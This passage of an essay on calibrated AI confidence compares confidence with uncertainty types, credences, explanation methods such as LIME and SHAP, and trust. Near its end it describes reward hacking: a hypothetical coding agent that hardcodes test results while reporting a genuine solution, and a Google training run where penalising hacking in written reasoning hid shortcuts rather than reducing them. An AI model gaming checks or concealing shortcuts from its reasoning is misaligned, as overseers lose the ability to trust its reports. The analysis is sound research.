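Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division is too simple for conversational agents and that researchers don't agree on what its terms mean. Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which puts it at the maximum for this coin. Others measure it by how many possibilities remain, which puts it close to the minimum because there are only two.

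Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data she collects. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, and others call it epistemic because a curve could. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so measuring both gave little more information than measuring one.

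The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to draw in conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. This uncertainty seems aleatoric because knowing more about films wouldn't remove it, but it also seems epistemic because a chatbot can ask which country the user means. According to a study that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, ambiguities like this affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to ask follow-up questions and explain in words what they are unsure about. They still consider the two terms useful in training, for example in choosing which data to collect, if researchers define them.

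Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and propose replacing the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They find that one popular account uses "aleatoric" for four quantities and "epistemic" for three. They start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. A person's uncertainty is the loss she expects from the action that looks best to her, and the reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower it. That amount depends on which data she gets. If she is uncertain about one coin, for example, tossing a different coin would not reduce her uncertainty.

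Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a model can only estimate how much of its uncertainty is reducible, and may do so badly. The 0.083 for the unfamiliar coin is such an estimate. If the coin is fair, no number of tosses will bring the expected score below 0.25. The two coins still differ, but the criticism counts against systems that present exact aleatoric and epistemic figures as facts about a case.

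### One answer in many groups

Suppose a model gives the year in which two countries signed a treaty. The model is correct in 80% of all its answers, 90% of its answers about history, 60% of its answers that give a year, and 72% of its answers about history that give a year. This answer belongs to all four groups, so each percentage could arguably be the right confidence for it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because narrower groups contain fewer past cases, and a group containing only this answer has none. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the same problem with the probability that a woman called Alice will die in the next year. It adds that machine learning usually works in the opposite direction, by learning a rule that assigns a probability to each individual.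 Checking that rule against outcomes still requires grouping individuals.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to criticise a common argument about fairness. Many writers hold that if a risk score is calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for people of every race. Hu replies that each person also belongs to groups defined by age, sex and other traits, and the score may be miscalibrated within those groups. These writers, Hu argues, haven't shown why race should determine what an individual's score means. A designer can't solve this by requiring calibration within every group, because the cases that an imperfect system gets wrong are also a group, and the system is miscalibrated within it.

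*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no real problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This is good advice for a law firm, which can test a chatbot on legal questions rather than trivia. It doesn't help a client who asks how likely one answer is to be right, unless she and the firm agree on which answers to compare it with.

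### Whether language models have degrees of belief

When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, listeners assume she is fairly sure it will rain. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine whether anything similar lies behind a language model's confidence figures. They treat credences as real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour, and they defend three claims.

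They first claim that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. These researchers speak of confidence in claims about the world, not only about the next token. Many also want models to be honest about their internal states, which makes sense only if models have such states.

They then argue that models may well have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a sentence the model is processing is true, and probes do better than chance. The activations therefore contain information about truth, but it doesn't follow that the model believes the sentence, let alone that it has a degree of belief in it.

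The third claim is sceptical: even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Keeling and Street examine three:

- **Asking the model.** The software picks the words of a stated confidence partly at random, so the model might have reported a different number.
- **Repeating the question.** The spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the raw scores before softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 at 2 and 0.98 at 0.5. Presumably a model's beliefs don't change when a user adjusts a setting. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a natural choice, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should then match a credence.
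- **Reading the probability of "Yes".** Other words also mean yes. Adding their probabilities together still leaves some probability on irrelevant words. Counting only the words for yes and no ignores "probably" and "perhaps". Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

The first of these objections is the weakest, because averaging many readings can still make a noisy instrument informative. The sensitivity to wording is more serious, but it isn't unique to machines. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, points out that people's beliefs aren't clearly defined or consistent either.

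Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some sceptics' argument that models could not have beliefs because they only predict words. They say this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and in the process humans came to track the truth, at least in some areas. Predicting text well might likewise require keeping track of what is true. They propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: it should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across subjects and influence what the model writes. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

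Later experiments provide evidence about coherence and influence, mostly from models' answers rather than their internal states. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two ranges that didn't overlap, but 0.82 rather than 0.78 to the combined range. Someone betting at those odds could profit whatever the stock did. Incoherence was common, though about a hundred times greater in the worst model than in the best. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, but modest adjustments were generally enough to produce it.

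*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities accounted for their choices in medical diagnosis tasks. The probabilities often didn't fully account for the choices, but the failures were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that even weaker models "can be usefully described as having degrees of belief", though they may not hold them as probabilities. These results support attributing credences to models if credences are states that help predict what a model will do. Keeling and Street meant the same kind of mental state that humans have, and experiments on choices alone can't establish that models have it.

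Calibration doesn't depend on what a model's confidence refers to. A mammography program with no beliefs can be well calibrated. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't require beliefs either, because the algorithm only adjusts the model's numbers to lower the average penalty. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which denies that a model's words mean anything, accepts that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from them.

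Good calibration doesn't show that a model is honest. Keeling and Street quote a warning from other researchers that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual". If models have credences, such a model might output "80%" while its own credence was something else, and its calibration record wouldn't reveal the difference. If models have no credences, statements like "I'm 80% sure" can still be well or badly calibrated, but they can't be sincere or insincere.

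## How confidence differs from explanation

An explanation of what an AI system does may give reasons that support its output or describe how the system produced it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes both when it defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Suppose a student copies the right answer from a neighbour, then writes a sound proof of it. The proof is a good argument but an unfaithful explanation, because it doesn't describe how the student got the answer.

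### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to be their own explanation. For example, a program might estimate the chance of cancer from two findings, a lump and calcium deposits. It gives 10% if neither is present, 20% for deposits alone, 30% for a lump alone and 80% for both. Anyone can read these four figures and see how the program reached its estimate for a given patient. Real models of this kind include decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, and regression models, which add up a weight for each finding.

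Neural networks are too large to read in this way, so researchers have developed methods that explain them from the outside. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the input's features. One popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In the cancer example, adding the lump first raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30, and adding it after the deposits raises it from 0.20 to 0.80. The lump's credit is the average of these two increases, 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.40. The deposits get 0.30, and the two credits add up to the total rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

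*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced another attribution method, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches and covers random selections of them to find which matter most to the answer.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the patient with both findings, the explanation might be that the estimate would have been 20% without the lump. Phillips and colleagues point out that counterfactuals need not reveal a model's inner workings, which suits companies that want to keep those workings secret.

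Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of this text influences the ones after it, so the written reasoning helps produce the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

### The argument for separate goals

The argument that confidence and explanation are separate goals has three premises:

1. Confidence is how likely an output is to be right, while an explanation is an account of what produced or supports it.
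2. A system can have either one without the other.
3. Either one can fail while the other succeeds.

Testing calibration requires different evidence from testing whether an explanation is faithful. Calibration can be checked using only the system's stated confidences and the outcomes. Checking faithfulness requires access to the system, but often doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues built classifiers that judged whether book and DVD reviews were positive. They limited each classifier to ten features per review, so they knew which ones it had used. LIME identified over 90% of those features on average, a result that didn't depend on whether the classifiers had judged the reviews correctly. Another common test is to delete the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how far the model's score falls.

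The same is true of SHAP, whose credits add up to the change in the model's estimate whether or not the estimate is accurate. If only half of the patients with both findings have cancer, the estimate of 0.80 is much too high, but credits of 0.40 and 0.30 still correctly describe how the model arrived at it.

Confidence and explanation are harder to separate when the explanation gives reasons to believe an answer, since good reasons make the answer more likely to be right. A doctor who learns that a lump has irregular edges has learned something about the chance of cancer, but she can't turn that into a probability unless she knows how often such lumps have been malignant.

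Calibrated confidence and explanation can easily occur separately. Foster and Vohra's randomised forecasting method produces calibrated probabilities of rain without any knowledge of the weather, so there are no reasons behind its forecasts. A clinic's rule to "biopsy every lump over two centimetres" fully explains each decision but contains no probability. Working out how often the biopsies find cancer would require the clinic's records.

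When a system gives both a confidence level and an explanation, both can succeed, both can fail, or either can succeed without the other. In the two-finding program, both succeed if cancer is present in 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of the four groups of patients.

An explanation can be faithful while the confidence is wrong. Suppose a readable model adds up points for cancer from a patient's findings, and softmax turns the total into a confidence. If a developer doubles all the points, a confidence of 0.88 becomes 0.98. Every patient still gets the same diagnosis, the findings keep the same relative weights, and anyone can still follow the sum. But the two versions can't both be calibrated, and nobody can tell which one is by reading the points.

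A classifier's confidence can also be calibrated when its explanation is misleading. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on explanation methods such as LIME, which run a model on altered inputs that differ from real ones. The attackers put a wrapper around a biased classifier that preserves its decisions on real cases but substitutes different outputs for the altered inputs, so the explanation can hide the bias. If the wrapper also preserves the confidences on real cases, a classifier that was calibrated before the attack is still calibrated after it.

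A coding agent's explanation and confidence estimate are both misleading if it copies the expected test results into its program, describes a genuine solution in its written reasoning, and reports a 95% chance that the program works.

The three premises therefore hold, so good performance on one goal is not evidence of good performance on the other. This doesn't mean designers should pursue the two goals in isolation. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, treats explainability and uncertainty measurement as separate aspects of trustworthy AI but argues that methods for improving one aspect often damage another. Calibration that holds only on average can fail for particular groups, and explanations can have the same weakness. Cresswell cites research which found that explanations of neural networks are quite often more faithful for some groups of people than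 for others.

### The case for counting confidence as explanation

NIST's report proposes four principles for explainable systems. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, and these explanations should be understandable to their audience and correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

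Phillips and colleagues illustrate this with a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program can reply that it found no bird, which they call "both an answer and an explanation". If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program can report that instead of guessing the species.

There is a good argument for this grouping. When a system declines to answer because its confidence is below a threshold, the low confidence causes the refusal, so reporting it is a faithful explanation. The same is true of many automated decisions. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system for which missing a cancer is 100 times as costly as a false alarm. To minimise the expected cost, it reports cancer whenever the probability is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Suppose it flags a woman whose probability of cancer is 3%. The probability and the two costs explain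 why the system flagged her scan despite a 97% chance that it was healthy, which a heat map can't explain.

Leaving out a system's limits can make its other explanations misleading. Suppose a program that identifies birds labels an apple a robin and highlights the red skin. The highlighting may accurately show what the program relied on, but it makes a senseless answer look well reasoned. To understand the program, a user needs to know that it has never learned about fruit.

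So confidence can be part of an explanation, particularly of what a system does, without being accurate. If the system gives 3% to women whose real chance of cancer is 0.3%, the 3% explains its decisions just as faithfully as an accurate figure would. NIST's principle requires sufficient confidence but doesn't mention calibration. Phillips and colleagues review dozens of studies that evaluate explanations, but they omit the evaluation of knowledge limits because they know of little work on it. Meteorologists had by then been scoring probabilities for decades, and Guo and colleagues had measured the calibration of neural networks four years earlier. Their methods wouldn't detect the apple, but they would show whether confidence at a threshold of, say, 0.9 means the system is right about 90% of the time. Grouping confidence with explanation seems to have caused this research to be overlooked.

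Hyatt (2020) noticed the omission in a public comment on NIST's draft, *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, and objected that the principle seemed to prevent an uncertain system from giving any answer. He proposed that a system should either operate only when it is confident enough or produce "a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate" that itself meets the four principles. For the blurry photograph, the program could report that the animal is certainly a bird, list a few species with their probabilities and rule out the rest. The final version of the principle still refers only to sufficient confidence.

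Hyatt's version is more useful when people need the information for different decisions. He describes an output that gives 50% to one possibility, 25% to a second and 5% to each of five others. A program with a threshold of 80% would return no answer, but a doctor could still order a test for one of the 5% possibilities if it was dangerous enough. Hyatt regarded calibration as part of research on explainable AI, not as a separate goal, but his wording would have made it a requirement in its own right.

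Bhatt and colleagues take a position between these two views, treating explanation and uncertainty as complementary forms of transparency, by which they mean giving people relevant information about a model. They complain that researchers have mostly used explainability as a proxy for transparency, although knowing why a model behaved as it did may not be enough to tell whether it is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. They also argue that a model with badly calibrated uncertainty can't be transparent, because it gives people false information. Their approach keeps the practical advantage of NIST's grouping, which is that designers must supply both explanation and uncertainty, but it doesn't judge one by the standards of the other.

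In *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, Seuss (2021) wants to bring explainable AI and uncertainty quantification closer together, calling them "two sides of the same coin". He asks researchers to build systems that return a decision, a degree of certainty and the source of any uncertainty. For example, a program that reads emotions from faces might report that a person "is classified as sad to 30% due to a covering of the mouth", and that the result would have been 80% happy if the mouth had been visible.

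The example also shows what can go wrong when a system combines confidence with explanation. It is unclear from the sentence whether the covered mouth is the reason for the verdict "sad" or the reason the figure is only 30%. The 80% is also a problem because it refers to a photograph that doesn't exist. Someone could check whether the program is calibrated on uncovered faces in general, but not whether this person would have looked happy. Seuss offers the idea as a call to action and reports no experiments.

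### A husky in the snow

A calibration record covers only past cases, and the system may have been right in those cases for bad reasons. An explanation can expose those reasons before they cause harm. This is the strongest objection to treating confidence as sufficient on its own, and the best-known example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning then saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After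 LIME showed them which patches of each photograph had mattered, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

If the classifier had given every answer a confidence of 0.8, it would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten photographs. On a new set in which all the huskies were in snow and all the wolves were on grass, it would have been wrong every time with the same confidence, and its calibration on the first ten would not have predicted this.

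Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how large the effect can be without deliberate sabotage. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism was right on 94.0% of its test data but only 57.3% of a new collection of websites, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. The researchers removed many of these clues and trained a second classifier, which was right on 88.6% of the test data and 69.0% of the websites. Someone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning, who saw explanations for only a few documents, mostly picked the one that did better. If the first classifier had been calibrated on the test data and had kept the same average confidence on the websites, it would have been overconfident by about 37 percentage points.

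The objection is correct that calibration on past cases doesn't guarantee calibration on new kinds of cases, which is a reason to pursue both calibration and explanation, as separate goals. The explanations were valuable because they revealed something that the record of right and wrong answers did not. But no student could have worked out from the highlighted snow how often the classifier would be wrong, because that depends on how many pictures of huskies in snow it will be given. Ribeiro and colleagues had to test the first text classifier on the websites to find that it was right on only 57.3% of them.

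The evidence is also less general than its fame suggests. Snow is an obvious shortcut once someone points it out, and 12 of the students had suspected it without help. The husky experiment had no comparison group that saw explanations of a good classifier, so the explanations might have lowered trust in any classifier. The text experiment is stronger because people chose between two classifiers, but they could recognise that an author's name is a poor guide to a document's subject. A radiologist might not recognise a faint texture left by one make of scanner, even if a heat map highlighted it.

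### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that demanding explanations from AI systems could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate systems. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. They are justified because experience and trials have shown that these drugs help, whereas theories about why a treatment should work have often been incomplete or wrong. Instead of requiring explanations, London would restrict each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

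Research on human explanations partly supports him. Phillips and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. As people become experts, their skills become more automatic and harder to put into words. Having to state a judgement explicitly can even make it worse. For example, people are usually bad at saying whether someone is lying, but can do better when researchers measure their impressions indirectly. Patients therefore already depend on doctors whose explanations may not reflect how they actually reached their judgements.

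One reply is that hospitals may not have to choose between readable models and accurate ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. As Phillips and colleagues summarise her view, people making high-stakes decisions should avoid an unreadable model unless they can prove that no readable one is as accurate. London places the burden of proof on the other side. Rudin's standard is demanding because it is usually much harder to prove that no such model exists than to search for one and fail to find it.

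A more serious reply comes from a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had used hospital records to train models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The records did show this, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A model could be perfectly calibrated on these patients and still be dangerous. If a hospital used the model's low probabilities to decide whom to treat at home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had made those probabilities low.

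Testing the predictions on more past patients wouldn't have revealed the danger, but a doctor who read the rule about asthma could see it at once. London could answer that the model should be tested as a drug is, by measuring what happens when doctors act on its predictions. Such a trial would probably have exposed the problem, but only by harming some of its patients. An explanation is a cheaper and safer way to find this kind of error, but only if the reader knows enough medicine to see that the rule is absurd.

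### Explaining doubt and doubting explanations

Confidence and explanation are separate goals, but they can overlap when people ask for an explanation of a model's confidence. CLUE, a method from Antorán and colleagues, identifies the features of an input that make a model uncertain by looking for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model more certain. For a blurred handwritten digit, this might be a clearer stroke that turns an uncertain 4 into a definite 9. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people could then judge whether the model's reasons for uncertainty match their own. This is close to what Seuss wants for the covered mouth. But such an explanation can't show whether the model is uncertain enough. It might correctly trace the uncertainty to a blurred stroke even if the model is far too confident about the digit.

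Explanations can also be uncertain. LIME hides patches of a photograph at random, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different explanations. Its results also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as how the patches are hidden, as *LIMEtree* (2020) shows with Ribeiro and colleagues' photograph of a husky. If each patch is filled with its own average colour, snow becomes an off-white block that still looks like snow. Hiding it may then hardly affect the model's output, so LIME may underestimate the snow's importance. Filling the patches with black gives a different explanation. *LIMEtree* argues that this sensitivity casts doubt on how much the snow mattered.

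That doubt applies to LIME more than to the original finding. The classifier in *LIMEtree* could also answer "chihuahua" or "Eskimo dog", so it wasn't the one that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to choose between wolves and huskies. They had evidence that didn't depend on LIME, because they had chosen the training photographs and had seen the classifier's answers vary with the snow in 60 others. But someone with only a heat map can't tell whether covering the patches differently would have produced a different map. It would help to know how likely the explanation is to be faithful, and that probability would need to be calibrated too.

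Written reasoning can be unfaithful because of what it leaves out. During training, a language model often earns a reward when its work passes an automatic check, and it may learn to pass the check without doing the task properly, which engineers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which engineers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model Google released.

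According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less. An engineer who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

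Written reasoning may be more informative when a model needs it to get the answer right. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, accept in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that such reasoning is frequently unfaithful, but say that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. On a task that requires long reasoning, the model has to write out the steps, so they should contain relevant information. Shah and Farquhar add that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the steps, although models tend to reason in ordinary language.

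Their argument may offer less protection against shortcuts, because a shortcut can make a hard task easy enough to need little written reasoning. It also doesn't establish whether a model will write down its doubts. If graders preferred answers that sounded certain, a penalty that teaches a model not to mention shortcuts could presumably also teach it not to mention doubts. The reasoning would then be a poor guide both to how the model reached its answer and to how likely the answer is to be right.

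## How confidence differs from trust

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas confidence is a probability that a system assigns. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose.

People tend to rely on machines they trust, but Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other things also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Her workload and her opinion of her own skill matter too. A researcher who counts how often people follow a program's advice is measuring their reliance, which may not reflect their trust.

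People can rely on a machine too much, which engineers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

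*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as diagnose correctly or keep records private. The paper calls each of these expectations a contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Doctors who trust a program because its screens look professional have unwarranted trust, even if the program is excellent.

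Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring how far trust is warranted by recording people's trust, making the system better or worse, and recording their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, the system's quality wasn't the cause of it. Researchers would have to give people time to notice the difference, though. A doctor who trusts a program because of last year's results won't react to a secret change made this morning, but her trust was still reasonable.

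### Two meanings of "calibration" and "confidence"

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches a machine's capabilities. They also describe two other properties of trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it follows particular functions and moments. Calibration and resolution have close parallels in forecasting. A doctor who has the same moderate trust in a program on every scan resembles System A, which gave all its answers a confidence of 0.7. Her trust may be right on average, but it doesn't help her decide which scans to check.

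A person's trust can be well calibrated even when the system's confidence is not. System C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.8 were both too high, but a doctor who has studied its record can calibrate her trust by reading them as 0.9 and 0.5. Another doctor might trust System B too much by treating all its answers as certain, even though B's confidences are accurate.

Trust is also harder to check. Confidence and success rate are on the same scale, so anyone can subtract one from the other. If a nurse rates her trust in a program at five out of seven, that rating doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. Researchers can test whether her trust rises when the program improves, but they need further assumptions to say that five is too high.

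The word "confidence" causes similar trouble. Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, which draws on interviews about AI in healthcare, uses it for something that people hold, individually or collectively. The report prefers it to "trust" because it treats trust as all or nothing, whereas confidence comes in degrees and can reasonably be low. In this sense, a clinician might have little confidence in a diagnosis to which the program gave a confidence of 0.95, and she could be right if the patient's other test results suggested something else. Health Education England is right that a trustworthy product can still produce outputs that a clinician should doubt. Lee and See allow for this without a separate word by treating trust itself as a matter of degree.

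### Trust without calibration, and calibration without trust

Suppose a hospital installs System B, and its doctors ignore it because an earlier program embarrassed them. The doctors distrust B even though it is calibrated, so calibration is not sufficient for trust. Their distrust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because B's own failings didn't cause it.

At another hospital, doctors trust System C because it is pleasant to use, although it is overconfident about every answer. So calibration isn't necessary for trust either. Jacovi and colleagues cite research on a similar effect in practice, where a tool's interface could increase doctors' confidence in it without significantly improving their accuracy.

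People can give or withhold trust for almost any reason, so whether a calibrated system deserves trust matters more than whether it receives it. A savings advice app might accurately estimate the chance that each fund will beat inflation, but the bank that owns it might have designed it to suggest only funds that pay the bank a commission. A customer who believed the app's probabilities would believe nothing false, but she could still end up with less money than if she had seen the other funds.

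The app could also give impartial advice but leak its customers' records. Cresswell describes attacks that try to work out whether a particular person's data were in a model's training set, and an app with a perfect calibration record could still be vulnerable to them. Calibration is therefore not enough to make an app trustworthy, unless the contract covers only the accuracy of its probabilities.

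Lee and See group people's reasons for trusting machines under performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). A calibration record is evidence about performance. The savings app has a good record, but that record doesn't show that the app's purpose is partly to benefit the bank.

People are right to trust a pocket calculator's arithmetic even though it doesn't report any confidence, so a system can be trustworthy without confidence reports. Users can do without them here because there are hardly any wrong answers to look out for. The calculator can also fairly be described as implicitly giving every answer a confidence of 1, and as calibrated because it is practically always right. But if a diagnostic program is right 70% of the time and doesn't give a confidence for each answer, or some other sign of which ones are doubtful, a doctor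 has to check all of them or none.

### Whether trust is only accurate belief

Someone could accept all four cases and still think that calibrated confidence is the core of trust when a person has to decide about a single output. Relying on an answer means acting as if it were true. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the answer is to be true and on what the person would gain or lose. On this view, she knows her own gains and losses, so all she needs from the system is the probability, which calibrated confidence provides. Her reliance is warranted if the strength of her belief in the answer matches that probability.

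The clinic that acted on any answer with a confidence above 0.75 can illustrate this. Suppose it gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses L by acting on a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of acting on it is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If a mistake costs three times as much as a right answer gains, L is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. With System B, the clinic acts on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and comes out ahead by 45 − 15, or 30. With C, it acts on all 100 and loses 20, because it takes C's figures at face value. With A, it never acts and gains nothing. A is as well calibrated as B, so anyone who makes this argument has to add that the confidences must also separate good answers from bad ones.

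Jacovi and colleagues give the argument some support. They imagine a model that does no better than chance on a yes-or-no task but is more likely to be right about some kinds of case than others. Users who learn which kinds can trust it more on those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They mention calibrated probabilities as one way to provide this access.

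The argument still holds when the stakes are high, but it is harder to apply. If a mistake does 999 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold rises to 0.999. Someone then has to show that answers with that confidence are wrong no more than once in 1,000 times. Being 95% sure of this would take about 3,000 such answers with no errors, and for a rare disease there may never be that many. At the other extreme, Jacovi and colleagues hold that there is no trust when a person has nothing to lose, so they dismiss experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

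Values are a more serious problem. An answer can have a probability of being right only if there is a standard for what is right, and some advice has no agreed standard. If a chatbot recommends surgery over years of medication, whether it is right depends partly on how the patient weighs a brief danger against a long inconvenience. A defender of the argument could say that the chatbot should give her the probability of each outcome and let her weigh them. This would help the patient, but not the customer of the savings app, who already had accurate probabilities.

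The defender could instead define warranted trust as belief that matches the probabilities of several events: that the app's estimate is right, that it shows the funds that suit the customer best, and that her records stay private. That may be correct as a theory of trust, but it gives up the claim about the system's confidence. The figure beside each fund covers only the first event, and calibrating it doesn't help her judge the other two.

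Accountability is harder still to express as a probability. Suppose a calibrated program gives a diagnosis a confidence of 0.9 and the diagnosis is wrong. The patient can't complain that the figure was misleading, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. She can still ask who decided that 0.9 was high enough to skip a second opinion, and who will compensate her. A success rate doesn't give anyone a duty to her. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation to the user.

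The argument also depends on the user knowing that the confidence is calibrated. She has reason to believe a figure of 0.9 only if someone has tested the system on cases like hers. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "extrinsic" for trust that comes from a system's behaviour rather than its reasoning, and say that it is essentially trust in the evaluation. The test data may contain mistakes, conditions may change after the test, or the chosen measure may not capture what the user cares about. A second score for how far to believe the first would also need testing.

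In practice, people often rely on an expert who vouches for the test and don't check further. Jacovi and colleagues point out that whether to believe the expert is a question of trust between people. A person deciding about one answer does need its probability of being correct. But she usually gets that probability from a system that other people have built and tested, and she can't judge from the system's confidence whether to trust them.

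### Trusting a record

Philosophers who study computer simulations have faced the same regress. No scientist can follow every step of a large simulation, so it isn't obvious why anyone should believe the results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, answer that scientists are justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They take the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated it with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

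Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek think that scientists also need reasons to regard the process as reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- a history of successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

They consider expert judgement weak by itself, though they say climate scientists have to depend on it more because data are scarce.

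Durán and Formanek discuss a study in which Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic of a flu-like illness in Italy with two programs. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into geographical areas. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, but the geographical program predicted that the epidemic would affect 5 to 10% more of the population. Durán and Formanek take the agreement on timing as a good reason to believe the predicted timing. However, both programs started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement can't rule out a mistake in those conditions.

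If a good record is enough, people can trust a system that nobody can explain. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies this reasoning to medical AI and reaches a conclusion close to London's about aspirin and lithium. In a later chapter, Durán extends the reasoning to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying their outputs by showing how they work.

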